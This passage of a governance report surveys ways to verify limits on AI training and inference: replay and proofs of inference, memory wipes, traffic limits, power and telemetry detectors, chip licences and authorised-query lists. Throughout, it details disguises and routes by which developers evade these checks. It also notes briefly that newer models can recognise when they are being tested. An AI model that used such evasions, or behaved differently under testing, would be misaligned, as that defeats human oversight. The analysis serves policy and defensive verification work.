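Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that needs less computation. The prover commits to every intermediate number in the model's calculation. The verifier picks one output number at random, checks that it follows from the numbers in the layer below, picks one of those, and continues down to the input. Checking isolated numbers did not work well, because a substituted model often differed noticeably only in its later layers. Following a whole path cut the prover's time from minutes to milliseconds in tests that included Llama-2-7B.

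However, this method reveals some of the model's internal values, and its main guarantee covers only cases where the model is swapped for one that behaves very differently. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes another lightweight method and puts the prover's extra overhead at under 1%.

All these measurements concern inference. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs could also cover training, but they say that no technical method for verifying training exists yet.

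| Part of the system | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Exact replay of inference | Working on Nvidia chips; full emulation tested on a model with 4 billion weights |
| Replay that allows for rounding | Working on models with 3 to 30 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Working on a model with 13 billion weights, but slow |
| Memory challenges | Early experiments |
| Taps and gateways that neither side has to trust | Design and a slow software simulation; similar commercial parts exist |
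| Sealed environment for replay | Design, with simpler precedents in warhead inspection |
| Software-only verification | Theoretical sketch |

### When every record is honest

Even if all these parts worked perfectly, they would show only that each sampled run was listed and truthfully declared. A developer that had split forbidden work into listed runs would still pass, like the student with her four film jobs.

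Cankaya wants the sealed computers to check for forbidden uses by having AI models read the sampled runs. But random sampling is a poor way to find requests that are parts of the same task. The audit with 100 proving chips examines about one request in 1.6 million, so the chance that it picks both of two particular requests on the same day is about one in 2.6 trillion.

Reviewing everything one customer ran would work better, and the old hashes would show that the prover had not altered those records. But the review would miss any pieces that ran in another data centre.

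*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test of a data centre's work as a whole. The test relies on a property that, according to the paper, inference jobs naturally have and frontier training necessarily lacks. The paper argues that a data centre could not pass while training a frontier model. It is less clear what such a test could do about a developer that used the monitored data centre only for inference and trained elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a developer that generates rollouts on the 95% of its compute under verification and calculates the training updates on the other 5%, in hidden data centres. If a listed model produced the rollouts, every replay would match.

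## Can permitted inference do the work of forbidden training?

Permitted inference can supply much of the computing needed for forbidden training, especially in reinforcement learning, where most of the computing can go into generating a model's attempts at tasks. Sensors can usually detect training on the chips they monitor, and disguising it takes a lot of resources. But the sensors are much less useful if those chips run only inference and the developer updates the model somewhere else.

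### Rollouts and weight updates

In each cycle of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a set of tasks, such as programming problems. Each recorded attempt is called a rollout. A program or another model scores the rollouts, and a training step then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The updated model attempts the next set. Only the training step changes the weights, so a rule that forbids training but allows inference permits the rest of the cycle.

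A model with N weights takes about 2N operations to generate a token and about 6N to train on one. If the developer trains on a fraction f of the tokens that the model generates, the share of operations that counts as training is

6Nf / (2N + 6Nf) = 3f / (1 + 3f).

A developer that trains on every rollout uses 75% of its operations for training. That share falls to 13% if it trains on only the most useful 5% of rollouts, and to 3% if it trains on only the most useful 1%. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an analysis by Joshua Clymer, cites several papers suggesting that a model learns little from most rollouts. A developer could therefore discard the great majority of them and still progress at a similar rate.

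Reinforcement learning normally uses rollouts from the model in training. That model changes every few minutes, so it soon stops matching any approved model, and replay could expose the mismatch. But a developer can also train a different model on an approved model's answers, as in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported. Every declaration about the approved model is then true. Because the approved model never improves, its answers are less useful for repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, but they are still training data.

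A rule on total compute can cover both practices, but a rule that only separates training from inference does not. The EU's threshold on total compute, for example, counts the operations used to generate synthetic training data.

### Three ways to stop hidden rollouts

Clymer asked which checks on inference would substantially slow training if governments had to introduce them quickly. The analysis allows for about 5% of a developer's compute being in secret data centres, because intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15%. With today's algorithms, Clymer would be confident of a substantial slowdown only if inspectors could do at least one of the following:

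- account for more than 95% of the computation on the monitored servers;
- wipe the servers' memory every few minutes;
- replay outputs accurately enough to keep hidden data below 0.01% of them.

For the first, inspectors would replay a sample of requests to estimate how much computing the declared inference needs, then compare this with the servers' capacity. If declared work fills more than 95% of that capacity, less than 5% is left for secret rollouts. The developer already has about that much computing capacity in its hidden data centres, so using the monitored servers as well would add little.

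Memory wipes work by keeping new versions of the model off the monitored servers. Clymer combines them with a limit of 100 kilobytes per second on the traffic into each rack of servers. At that speed, a 3-gigabyte part of a model would take more than eight hours to arrive, and a wipe every few minutes would erase it long before it finished arriving. After each wipe, the operator could reload the approved model over a faster connection reserved for such models.

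The limit on hidden data stops nearly all rollouts from getting back to where training happens. If hidden data can make up at most 0.01% of the output, the developer can recover at most about one rollout in 10,000. In an experiment that Clymer cites, keeping only one rollout in 16 already made reinforcement learning less effective.

Clymer also assessed whether governments could deploy each measure securely with a year's preparation:

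| Measure | Feasible within a year? |
|---|---|
| Removing the fast cables between racks | Yes |
| Limiting bandwidth with simple devices | Yes, down to about 100 kilobytes per second |
| Replaying outputs | Probably, but perhaps not with hidden data below 1% |
| Wiping memory | Perhaps not, because more than 99.99% of a rack's memory would have to go |
| Accounting for computation or memory | Probably, though nobody had demonstrated a robust version |

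The first two are the easiest, but neither meets any of the three requirements by itself. Clymer later added a note saying that it does seem feasible to develop these measures at short notice. The note lists memory accounting and replay as probably workable, but does not list memory wipes.

Replay looks closest to meeting its requirement. Rinberg and colleagues' version leaves 0.5% open, which is 50 times Clymer's limit, but exact replay would meet that limit, at least for the replies themselves.

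Clymer expects that developers would need at least a year to work around any one of the three measures, but is much less confident that this would hold while AI systems were rapidly inventing new algorithms. The measures rely on training needing far more communication than inference, which may not always be the case. A person who trips over a shoelace can pass on the lesson in one sentence, without relaying the whole experience, and future models might be able to share what they learn almost as briefly.

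### Accounting for computation with a power meter

A chip's electricity use is only a rough measure of its work, because some operations use much more electricity than others. Every operation uses some, and the operator cannot forge the readings of a meter that the inspector controls. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.79 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an Nvidia A100, depending mainly on the number format and the values in the calculation. The same amount of electricity could therefore power about 25 times as many operations in one case as in another.

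Suppose the inspector has confirmed that the declared work ran, and in which number format. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that this work takes up. The hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, as a share of capacity, is at most

h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b.

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation might use, r_hidden is the least that a hidden operation might use, and b allows for uncertainty about how much power is used for things other than computing. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

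In the worst case, h is 0.42, and the formula gives

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16.

The meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a simpler number format, which the chip processes twice as fast. It is pessimistic because it assumes that every quantity has its least favorable value at once. In an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity without changing the total energy.

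Replay, in which the inspector reruns the declared work and measures its energy use, lowers the bound considerably, to 0.34. This works only if the inspector also knows the chip's clock speed, which no deployed technology can yet confirm from outside. If we also assume that the hidden work resembles real AI calculations and that the chip stayed busy throughout, the bound falls to 0.059. Even with all these favourable assumptions, the meter narrowly misses Clymer's 5%. A trusted measurement of the power not used for computing could reduce the bound to 0.03. These figures come from one type of chip, and nobody has extended the calculation to a whole data centre.

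### The first memory-wipe tests

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports the first tests of wiping a server's memory and proving that it was wiped. The tests applied the memory challenge described earlier to nearly all of the server's memory instead of only the spare part. Sending enough data to fill a whole rack, about 500 terabytes, would take nearly three hours over a 400-gigabit connection, so the engineers had the server calculate the data from a short starting value.

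A dishonest server could then keep the starting value, leave its memory unchanged, and recalculate whatever the inspector asked for. To prevent this, the engineers made each item depend on many earlier ones, so that recalculating any item takes at least 65,536 hashes. They allowed one millisecond for a reply, in which the test server's main processor could calculate only about 41,000.

This made filling the memory slow. The first version of the method had to calculate about 2,000 times as many items as the memory could hold, so filling 130 gibibytes would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into sections and filling them in parallel was much faster. From tests on a server with H200 chips, Amodo Design estimates that wiping a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without disks and about 24 hours with them. The company's test drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes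 per second but averaged only about 160 when the engineers filled it completely.

A 43-minute wipe is far too slow to repeat every few minutes, because the server would do almost nothing else. A daily wipe would take up only 3% of the server's time. But at 100 kilobytes per second, 8.6 gigabytes could arrive between wipes, nearly three times the 3-gigabyte part in Clymer's example.

A model could also survive in memory that the wipe misses. A rack might have 19,200 gigabytes of chip memory, and a 1-gigabyte model would fit in 0.005% of it. Amodo Design thinks a stripped-down operating system could keep the unwiped memory below one gibibyte, but it has more work to do on the software that controls the AI chips. It is also considering data centres that keep disks separate from the servers, which would remove the slowest part of the wipe.

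### Limits on the traffic between servers

During ordinary training, copies of a model exchange very large updates. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, a full update at 16 bits per weight is about 1.3 terabytes, and the copies might exchange one every ten seconds. Inference needs far less communication because each copy can answer its own requests. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested whether limiting traffic between servers could prevent training while allowing inference.

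The researchers used two servers with two A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images produced peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second. They proposed a limit of one megabyte per second, with an exception for loading a model at the start.

DiLoCo, the low-communication method that Rahman considered for training across small sites, reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected it because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. A hard limit on the transfer rate would prevent such bursts. At one megabyte per second, the original 10 terabytes would take nearly four months to transfer and the 100 gigabytes a little over a day. The limit would still slow DiLoCo, but a further hundredfold reduction in traffic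 would make the delay trivial for a run of this size.

Larger models have to exchange more data during training. One megabyte per second is slightly below the internet speed at which Rahman estimates that a secret 10^25-operation network would become about 90 times as expensive. A limit inside registered data centres would not slow home connections. But Rahman's estimate is for sites of 16 chips. A rack with 100 chips could do more of the training internally, so the limit would affect it less.

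Setting the limit too low would interfere with honest work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 at full speed need about 1.4 megabytes per second, which is above their proposed limit. Clymer bases a much lower limit on average use. Google's reported 480 trillion tokens a month, spread over about 3 million H100-equivalents, works out at roughly 20 kilobytes per second for a rack of 100. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second is above that average but could slow a busy rack considerably.

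The prototype's monitor was software on the developer's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say a developer could easily falsify its reports. Inspectors could measure traffic more reliably with devices on the cables, like the taps in Cankaya's design. Even a perfect limit would not stop a developer from training a small model inside one group of servers, and it might not stop fine-tuning methods that change only a few weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also leave open whether such a limit would prevent reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

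### Readings from the chip

Nvidia's chips report their power draw, temperature, memory use and several other measurements without revealing any code or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that uses nine of these readings, taken once a second, to distinguish training from other work. On data from 1,404 runs across nine chip models, the program was right 98.2% of the time and mistook about 3% of the other work for training.

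They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the program to detect them. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one of the 20 families of disguise out of the retraining at a time. The program still recognised at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips together, partly because traffic between chips gave more clues. Its lowest recognition rate was 43%, against a disguise designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the program.

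These results depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud company can reasonably assume they are, because its customers do not control the underlying machine. The program could therefore help with the job-sorting step in Seferis and Fist's plan for detecting split training runs. A developer that owns its chips could forge the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari say that inspectors would need tamper-resistant hardware to collect them.

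### Current in the supply cable

A probe clamped around a chip's power cable avoids this problem, although somebody has to install and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current flowing to an H200 in five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

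The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw when the chip updated the weights, because memory speed limits that step. The disguise that was hardest to detect placed short updates to a few weights among long stretches of inference, and the program caught it only 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model. When Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the power drop, detection rose to at least 98%.

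Kimpson took the opposite approach in November 2026 and taught a program to recognize only permitted work. Anything else raises an alarm, so the inspector doesn't have to anticipate every disguise. The program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted use, though the chip was idle for most of that time. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

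In the worst case, an operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records examples of permitted work, and the program then misses hidden training without any sign of a fault. Contaminating about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm level reduced detection of one disguise to zero. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and later test the alarm with training of their own. They would also need recordings from several days, because with recordings from a single day the program wrongly flagged 29% of permitted work on other days. Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a small model with 168 million weights.

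An alarm from this system means only that the work was undeclared. The alarm sounded almost continuously during scientific calculations and other non-AI work that was not on the list, which is the correct result under a rule that forbids everything unlisted.

### The rhythm of a data centre's power

Inspectors could meter the cable that supplies power to the building, even though they may not be able to put a probe on every chip. In synchronous training, all the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange updates, about once a second. The building's power use falls during each pause, so it follows a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because requests arrive and finish at irregular times.

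The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, and a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used a method from sonar that follows a drifting signal. It divides five minutes of readings into n overlapping frames and finds the path through them that maximises

V = (1/n) × [Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|].

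L(k_j, j) measures how strongly the frequency k_j stands out in frame j, and λ penalizes jumps between frequencies. Training scores highly because one slowly moving frequency stands out in nearly every frame. Random fluctuations in inference may stand out briefly, but following them requires large jumps.

In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needs only two meter readings a second. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work between pauses could defeat it. The strongest version of this disguise hid training in up to 73% of windows, and 13% of runs escaped detection for a full day.

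A 27% chance of detection in each window does not make detection practically certain over the 288 windows in a day, because the windows are not independent. The disguise worked much better at some rhythms than at others. At the rhythms where it worked best, the meter flagged training barely more often than innocent inference, so watching for longer would have helped little. In small-scale training of a model with 30 million weights, the disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same quality by 93%.

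Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power readings because they had no measurements from a large data centre. Their method could miss asynchronous training, and it can wrongly flag other work that has a regular cycle. A battery that smoothed the load could also hide training's rhythm from the meter, unless inspectors placed another meter between the battery and the chips.

### What a violator pays and what inspectors miss

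Sensors make hidden training slower and more expensive, but a determined state could afford most of the disguises. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28 to 69%, so a violator would need between 1.4 and 3.3 times as much chip time. If a disguise required 93% more compute, a twelve-day run on ten thousand H100s would take about 23 days. Using several kinds of sensor might make hidden training more expensive still, because training that hides the rhythm of a whole data centre still has to update the weights on each chip. None of these experiments tested one disguise against both kinds of sensor.

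The bigger weakness is that most of these detectors look for weight updates or the traffic they cause, and a chip that only generates rollouts produces neither. Clymer's three requirements are meant to close this gap, but they assume the developer is running an unapproved model. If an approved model generates the training material openly, declared work can account for all the computation, the developer can reload the approved model after every memory wipe, and the developer doesn't need to hide anything in the replies. Inspectors would then have to find the hardware that does the training or control who receives the outputs.

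The hardware needed for the weight updates could be small. Suppose a developer spends 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning and trains on 1% of the tokens generated. The weight updates take about 2.9 × 10^23 operations, which 16 H100s at full speed could perform in about seven months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a cluster of that size go unregistered. The run would also be well below a limit of 10^24 operations that counted only weight updates, although it would be ten times the limit if rollouts were counted too.

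## What should a list of authorised queries contain?

Where permitted answers could add up to something harmful, a list should authorise whole projects. A list of approved questions is easier to enforce but blocks most research, while a list of approved models lets people split restricted work in any way those models can handle. Each project's entry would name the people, the work, the model, a total budget and where the results must stay. Access schemes that AI companies ran in 2026 already included several of these items.

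Suppose twelve chemists at a university laboratory want a powerful model's help to develop an antifungal drug. The model's provider restricts access because the model could also help somebody plan a chemical weapon. The provider has no reason to suspect this laboratory, but one of the chemists might misuse the access, or somebody might steal a login.

### Exact queries and forms with blanks

The strictest list would contain exact queries. For example, a provider could approve 400 questions, word for word, and refuse everything else. It could generate and store one answer to each, so the closure (everything a user could work out by combining authorised queries with their own resources) would depend on 400 fixed texts.

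That makes the closure unusually easy to test. An extra answer never reduces what somebody can work out, so instead of checking every combination, the provider can give all 400 answers to a team of experts and see whether they can assemble anything forbidden. Opening more accounts would not help an evader, because the test assumes the evader has every answer. Nobody can run their own computations on the service, since it only hands out stored text. To enforce the list, the provider's software only has to compare each request with the approved wording.

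The drawback is that the laboratory can hardly use the model for research, because its most useful questions are about its latest results, and nobody could have listed those questions in advance.

A form with blanks allows more queries. For example, the form "Predict how well [compound] dissolves in [solvent] at [temperature]" permits 400,000 queries if users can choose from 500 compounds, 40 solvents and 20 temperatures. No team could read that many answers, but the provider could generate them all and test whether access to them helps a weaker model answer forbidden questions.

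The software has to check what goes into each blank. No blank can accept free text, because a user could paste any request into a form that says "Explain this procedure: [text]". If users choose from menus instead, they cannot enter compounds that nobody has made yet, which are what a drug laboratory works on.

### Models, purposes and projects

If the list names a model and permits any input, the closure covers everything the model can contribute over any number of prompts, including training data for another model. The checker only has to confirm which model ran, and replay can show that without revealing the prompts to the checker. Splitting a forbidden task into permitted queries would then help only as far as the approved model could contribute to that task.

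Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* applied a version of this rule in 2026. Researchers in biology and chemistry could use Anthropic's Opus models, while its more capable Fable models still blocked professional biology and drug development. Under such a rule, our chemists could ask an Opus model anything its filters allowed, but would lose the help of the best model.

If a list of purposes authorises "drug development", its closure includes every answer that somebody can obtain by describing a request that way. A checker would need to know what a chemist intends but has only the chemist's description. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A list of purposes also blocks exploratory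 work with no clear purpose yet, and honest people who describe their work badly.

The last option is to authorise named users for a defined project, as with the twelve chemists and their antifungal drug. A checker needs the users' verified identities, a description of the project and the full history of their requests. The closure is then everything the users can assemble from answers that fit the project.

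This changes the problem Sun and colleagues identified, that blocking a piece of a harmful task burdens ordinary users if many of them want the same piece. A reviewer can challenge an antifungal project for asking a question it has no good reason to ask, without affecting the thousands of other customers who may have one. A dishonest chemist could still propose a project that really needs the sensitive pieces, or share the work with a friend at another approved laboratory. People without an institution may find it hard to get approval, and a team whose research changes direction has to apply again.

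| What the list authorises | What its closure includes | What a checker must see | Ordinary use it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact queries | Whatever follows from a fixed set of answers | The wording of each query | Nearly all new research |
| Forms with menus | Whatever follows from a large but countable set of answers | The content of each blank | Anything missing from the menus, such as new compounds |
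| Named models, any input | Everything those models can contribute | Which model ran | Work that needs a stronger model |
| Stated purposes | Anything a user can describe as serving the purpose | The user's intentions, which nobody can observe directly | Exploratory or badly described work |
| Named users with a project | What those users can assemble within the project | Identity, project and full history | Unaffiliated users and unplanned changes of direction |

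### Budgets built into chips

A project entry is much stronger when some of its conditions apply to all the queries together. The simplest such condition is a cumulative budget. Budgets suit large computations far better than they suit the chemists' case, where a cap on the number of queries would achieve little because the harmful tasks in DecompBench needed only six pieces on average.

Offline licensing would build a computing budget into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or slows down. Petrie (2024) gives the most detailed design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. In it, a licence is a small file that names one chip, gives a number of clock cycles and carries a regulator's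 digital signature. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used, and counts down the cycles as it works. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops until the owner supplies another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.8 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last a little over six days and permit at most about 5.5 × 10^20 operations. A training run of 10^24 operations would therefore need about 1,800 licences. A regulator who considered each application separately could approve all 1,800 without noticing that they belonged to one run. Each chip enforces only its own limit, so someone has to add up the licences to limit the owner's total use.

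Counting cycles helps against splitting, because the total is the same however many jobs the owner divides the work into and whether they call it training or inference. But the count doesn't show whether the chip was used for a climate simulation or a forbidden model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes budgets in operations rather than cycles, which would match legal thresholds more closely.

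Petrie identifies several ways around the budget. Owners could stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them, so the regulator should ask for proof that they have used the old ones. Owners could also try to reuse a licence. Recording used licences in memory that nobody can rewrite would prevent this, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of such memory. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would last about 21 months with licences of the example size. Larger licences would make the bits last longer but give the regulator fewer chances to intervene. Without changes to the hardware, somebody with the right equipment could also tamper with the chip, though Petrie expects this to be difficult to repeat on thousands of chips.

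### Identity, records and shared reports

Budgets and histories are of little use if one customer can open ten accounts. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions, each organisation applies once and then assigns places to its staff, so all their work is linked to one verified customer. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to confirm that a named person oversees the access, and requires them to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Under such rules, the chemists' own university would help to catch an insider, and it may know far more about the chemists than the provider does.

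Records have to last as long as the work they cover. Under the 30-day retention rule that Anthropic introduced in June 2026, a reviewer of an eighteen-month drug project could see only the most recent 30 days of conversations, plus any older ones that the company's automatic systems had flagged or that the law required it to keep. Storing everything for eighteen months would be much more intrusive. A compromise would be to keep a short description of each request for the length of the project and delete the text sooner.

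Even complete records cover only the queries sent to one provider. If the laboratory had access to two companies' models, a chemist could divide a forbidden task between them. Providers could fix this, at least for flagged customers, by sharing reports. Existing cooperation addresses a different problem. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* describes work by Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. This helps companies discuss a trick that gets past a filter, but it would not show either provider that the same chemist was using both.

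### Controlling where answers go

Splitting restricted work into permitted queries succeeds only if the user can combine the answers without asking anyone. Anthropic's rules for security firms with outside customers restrict this directly. In what the company calls a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and customers receive only a finished product, such as a report or repaired code. Customers never write prompts or see the model's raw output. A chemistry service could work the same way, with approved staff answering the laboratory's questions. The staff would notice if the questions began to add up to restricted work, but they would also slow the research.

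OpenAI has a simpler rule for Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity work. Approved organisations may not resell their access, pass it on or build it into products for others. Without such a rule, one approved customer could supply answers to any number of unapproved customers.

### An offence of splitting with intent

A law could make it an offence to split work in order to evade a rule, as US law does for cash deposits. Requiring intent to evade is even more important for AI, because ordinary agent software divides most long tasks into smaller requests. If splitting alone were illegal, many programmers would be breaking the law.

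Registering projects makes intent easier to prove. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that when researchers must register their plans in advance, a violation means either that the reviewers made a mistake or that somebody went around the process. For example, if a chemist sent a few odd questions through three borrowed accounts instead of the laboratory's own, curiosity would be a less plausible explanation.

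Scher and colleagues' draft agreement to prevent superintelligence would largely avoid the question of intent by presuming that any unauthorised AI development that breaks its training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. That presumption is reasonable between states that have agreed to the limits, but a criminal court should require more before it punishes an individual. The agreement also forbids governments to disperse chips, or rotate small stocks of them between sites, to escape monitoring. A criminal offence would not deter people whom investigators cannot identify or reach.

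The laboratory's full entry might then look like this:

| Part of the entry | What it would say |
|---|---|
| Users | Twelve named chemists, with verified identities |
| Project | Development of one family of antifungal compounds |
| Model | One named version |
| Budget | A yearly total for all twelve together |
| Outputs | Stay in the laboratory's own systems; no resale or sharing of access |
| Records | Descriptions for the length of the project; full text for a shorter time |
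| Changes | New subjects need an amendment |
| Expiry | After a year, or when the model changes |

### What the draft agreement would check

The agreement by Scher and colleagues combines several kinds of list. Training runs up to 10^22 operations, about a week on 16 H100s, need no approval. Above that, a developer must hand over all the code and data in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. The run may use only methods on an AI Technique Whitelist. The draft bans new runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. The body that keeps the list can make exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

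Inspectors read the whole program, so they can judge how approved methods work together within one run. Work spread over several runs is harder to judge. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, but it does not specify whether successive runs on the same new model count towards one total. If they don't, a developer could train a small model in a hundred runs of 10^22 operations each and reach 10^24 without asking for permission. The final text should count all the compute that goes into a model, as the EU does.

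For inference, the draft permits existing models with almost any input. Scher and colleagues defended this in 2025 because existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much by themselves. They also warned that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. In a 2026 paper, Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. If so, much of the research that the agreement forbids could be done through permitted queries to existing models.

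### Monitoring inference for restricted research

Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. One is to run classifiers over all inference, including prompts, tool calls and answers. Many AI companies already do this for other subjects, so adding AI research would be easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the monitoring covers everything would be much harder. Users could also disguise their requests. And because inference needs few chips, the monitoring would have to include nearly every relevant cluster.

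Another proposal is to let chips run only approved models. This avoids the need to read requests but depends on knowing what each model can do. Dangerous abilities are hard to rule out, which Scher thinks is a reason to list permitted models rather than forbidden ones. The nearest precedent, software meant to stop people copying films and music, has a poor record.

Some other proposals apply to a whole body of work. Organisations could register research plans in advance and keep records for inspectors. Outsiders could also test finished models for unexplained gains in ability. This is the most direct check on the combined result, as it would reveal progress however the developer had divided the research. However, it works only on models that the developer hands over, and newer models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested.

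Much of the research could also be done without authorised queries. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft agreement would not require clusters of that size to be registered.

### Compute accounting and access to cyber models

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would apply compute accounting to a data centre's whole workload. The operator would show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A restricted project made up entirely of permitted jobs would still pass, because all its chip-hours would be explained.

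Cyber access programmes start with the customer instead. Anthropic has three tiers and asks applicants to describe their organisation, work and security measures. It reviews every applicant for the highest tier with the US government. OpenAI has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It approves a particular organisation and workspace or software project, and customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test. Reduced refusals are off by default, so an approved user must turn them on for the work that needs them.

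These programmes authorise named users and, less precisely, their projects. Descriptions such as "malware analysis" or "vulnerability research" are so broad that they could cover many parts of a dishonest employee's attack. Both companies can also look for patterns across requests. Anthropic does this with stored data, while OpenAI requires its automatic pattern-checking system for projects that use GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialised model, and retain no data.

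| Scheme | What it checks one item at a time | What it checks as a set |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | Each training run above 10^22 operations | Total chip use at each declared site; dispersal of chips to evade rules |
| Monitoring of restricted research | Prompts, tool use and answers | Registered plans, records and unexplained gains in ability |
| Offline licensing | Each licence, on one chip | An owner's total, if the regulator adds up licences |
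| Compute accounting | Each declared job | Whether unexplained chip-hours leave room for a violation |
| Cyber access programmes | Requests that the remaining filters examine | The customer's identity and stated work; patterns across requests |

Treaty proposals focus less on customers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four would require approval before training, three would use offline licensing, two would license developers or users, and only two would make computing companies check their customers' identities. This emphasis makes sense if the likely violator is a government, but a private evader is more likely to exploit the lack of identity checks. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips the weakest point of all, and a list of authorised queries would not affect those chips.

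### Privacy

Checking a set of queries requires somebody to keep more information. Anthropic backed away from its 30-day data retention rule in September after businesses objected, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that eligible customers can use the new models with no retention until the company's replacement system is ready. Until then, Anthropic has no stored history for those customers to search for split tasks.

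Anthropic defended retention by saying that its staff could not read conversations by default. Only a small group of reviewers could open flagged conversations, and a log they could not alter recorded each time they did. These limits address concerns about casual snooping but not about a data breach or a court order.

It is better to collect different information for different risks. Enforcing a chip budget requires no prompts, and enforcing a list of approved models requires only proof of which model ran. Collecting full project histories is worth the loss of privacy only for subjects where a few answers could do serious harm.

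### False blocks

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it deliberately sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. By August 2026 it had reduced these diversions by about 85%, mainly by describing harmless uses in more detail. Its next release cut cybersecurity interruptions per session by about 60%. Questions about toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so our chemists would have benefited little. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers.

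The usual remedy is to approve projects, because a provider can relax its filters for people it has checked. By September 2026, OpenAI was offering a specialised research model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lists medicinal chemistry among the model's uses. An antifungal laboratory might well qualify.

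Some of the mistakes then occur in judging applications rather than requests. Individuals can get only the lowest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme and cannot apply for Daybreak Red. A skilled researcher without an employer may be unable to get access, and a wrongly rejected applicant loses much more than someone who has a single question blocked. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, at least makes each mistake less harmful.

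### Power over the list

Whoever keeps the list can use it against rivals or critics. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that rules built identically into every chip are hard to use against one owner, whereas licences let an authority target a particular owner. If a chip needs a licence even for general use, the authority can shut it off remotely.

Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. If any two out of three are enough, no single regulator can issue an improper licence or block a proper one. Requiring all three would make improper licences even harder to issue, but any one regulator could block every licence. The draft agreement takes the stricter approach, since either the American or the Chinese inspectors can stop a training run.

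Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. Only readers who share that forecast will find this persuasive. Their practical suggestions are useful either way: control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them.

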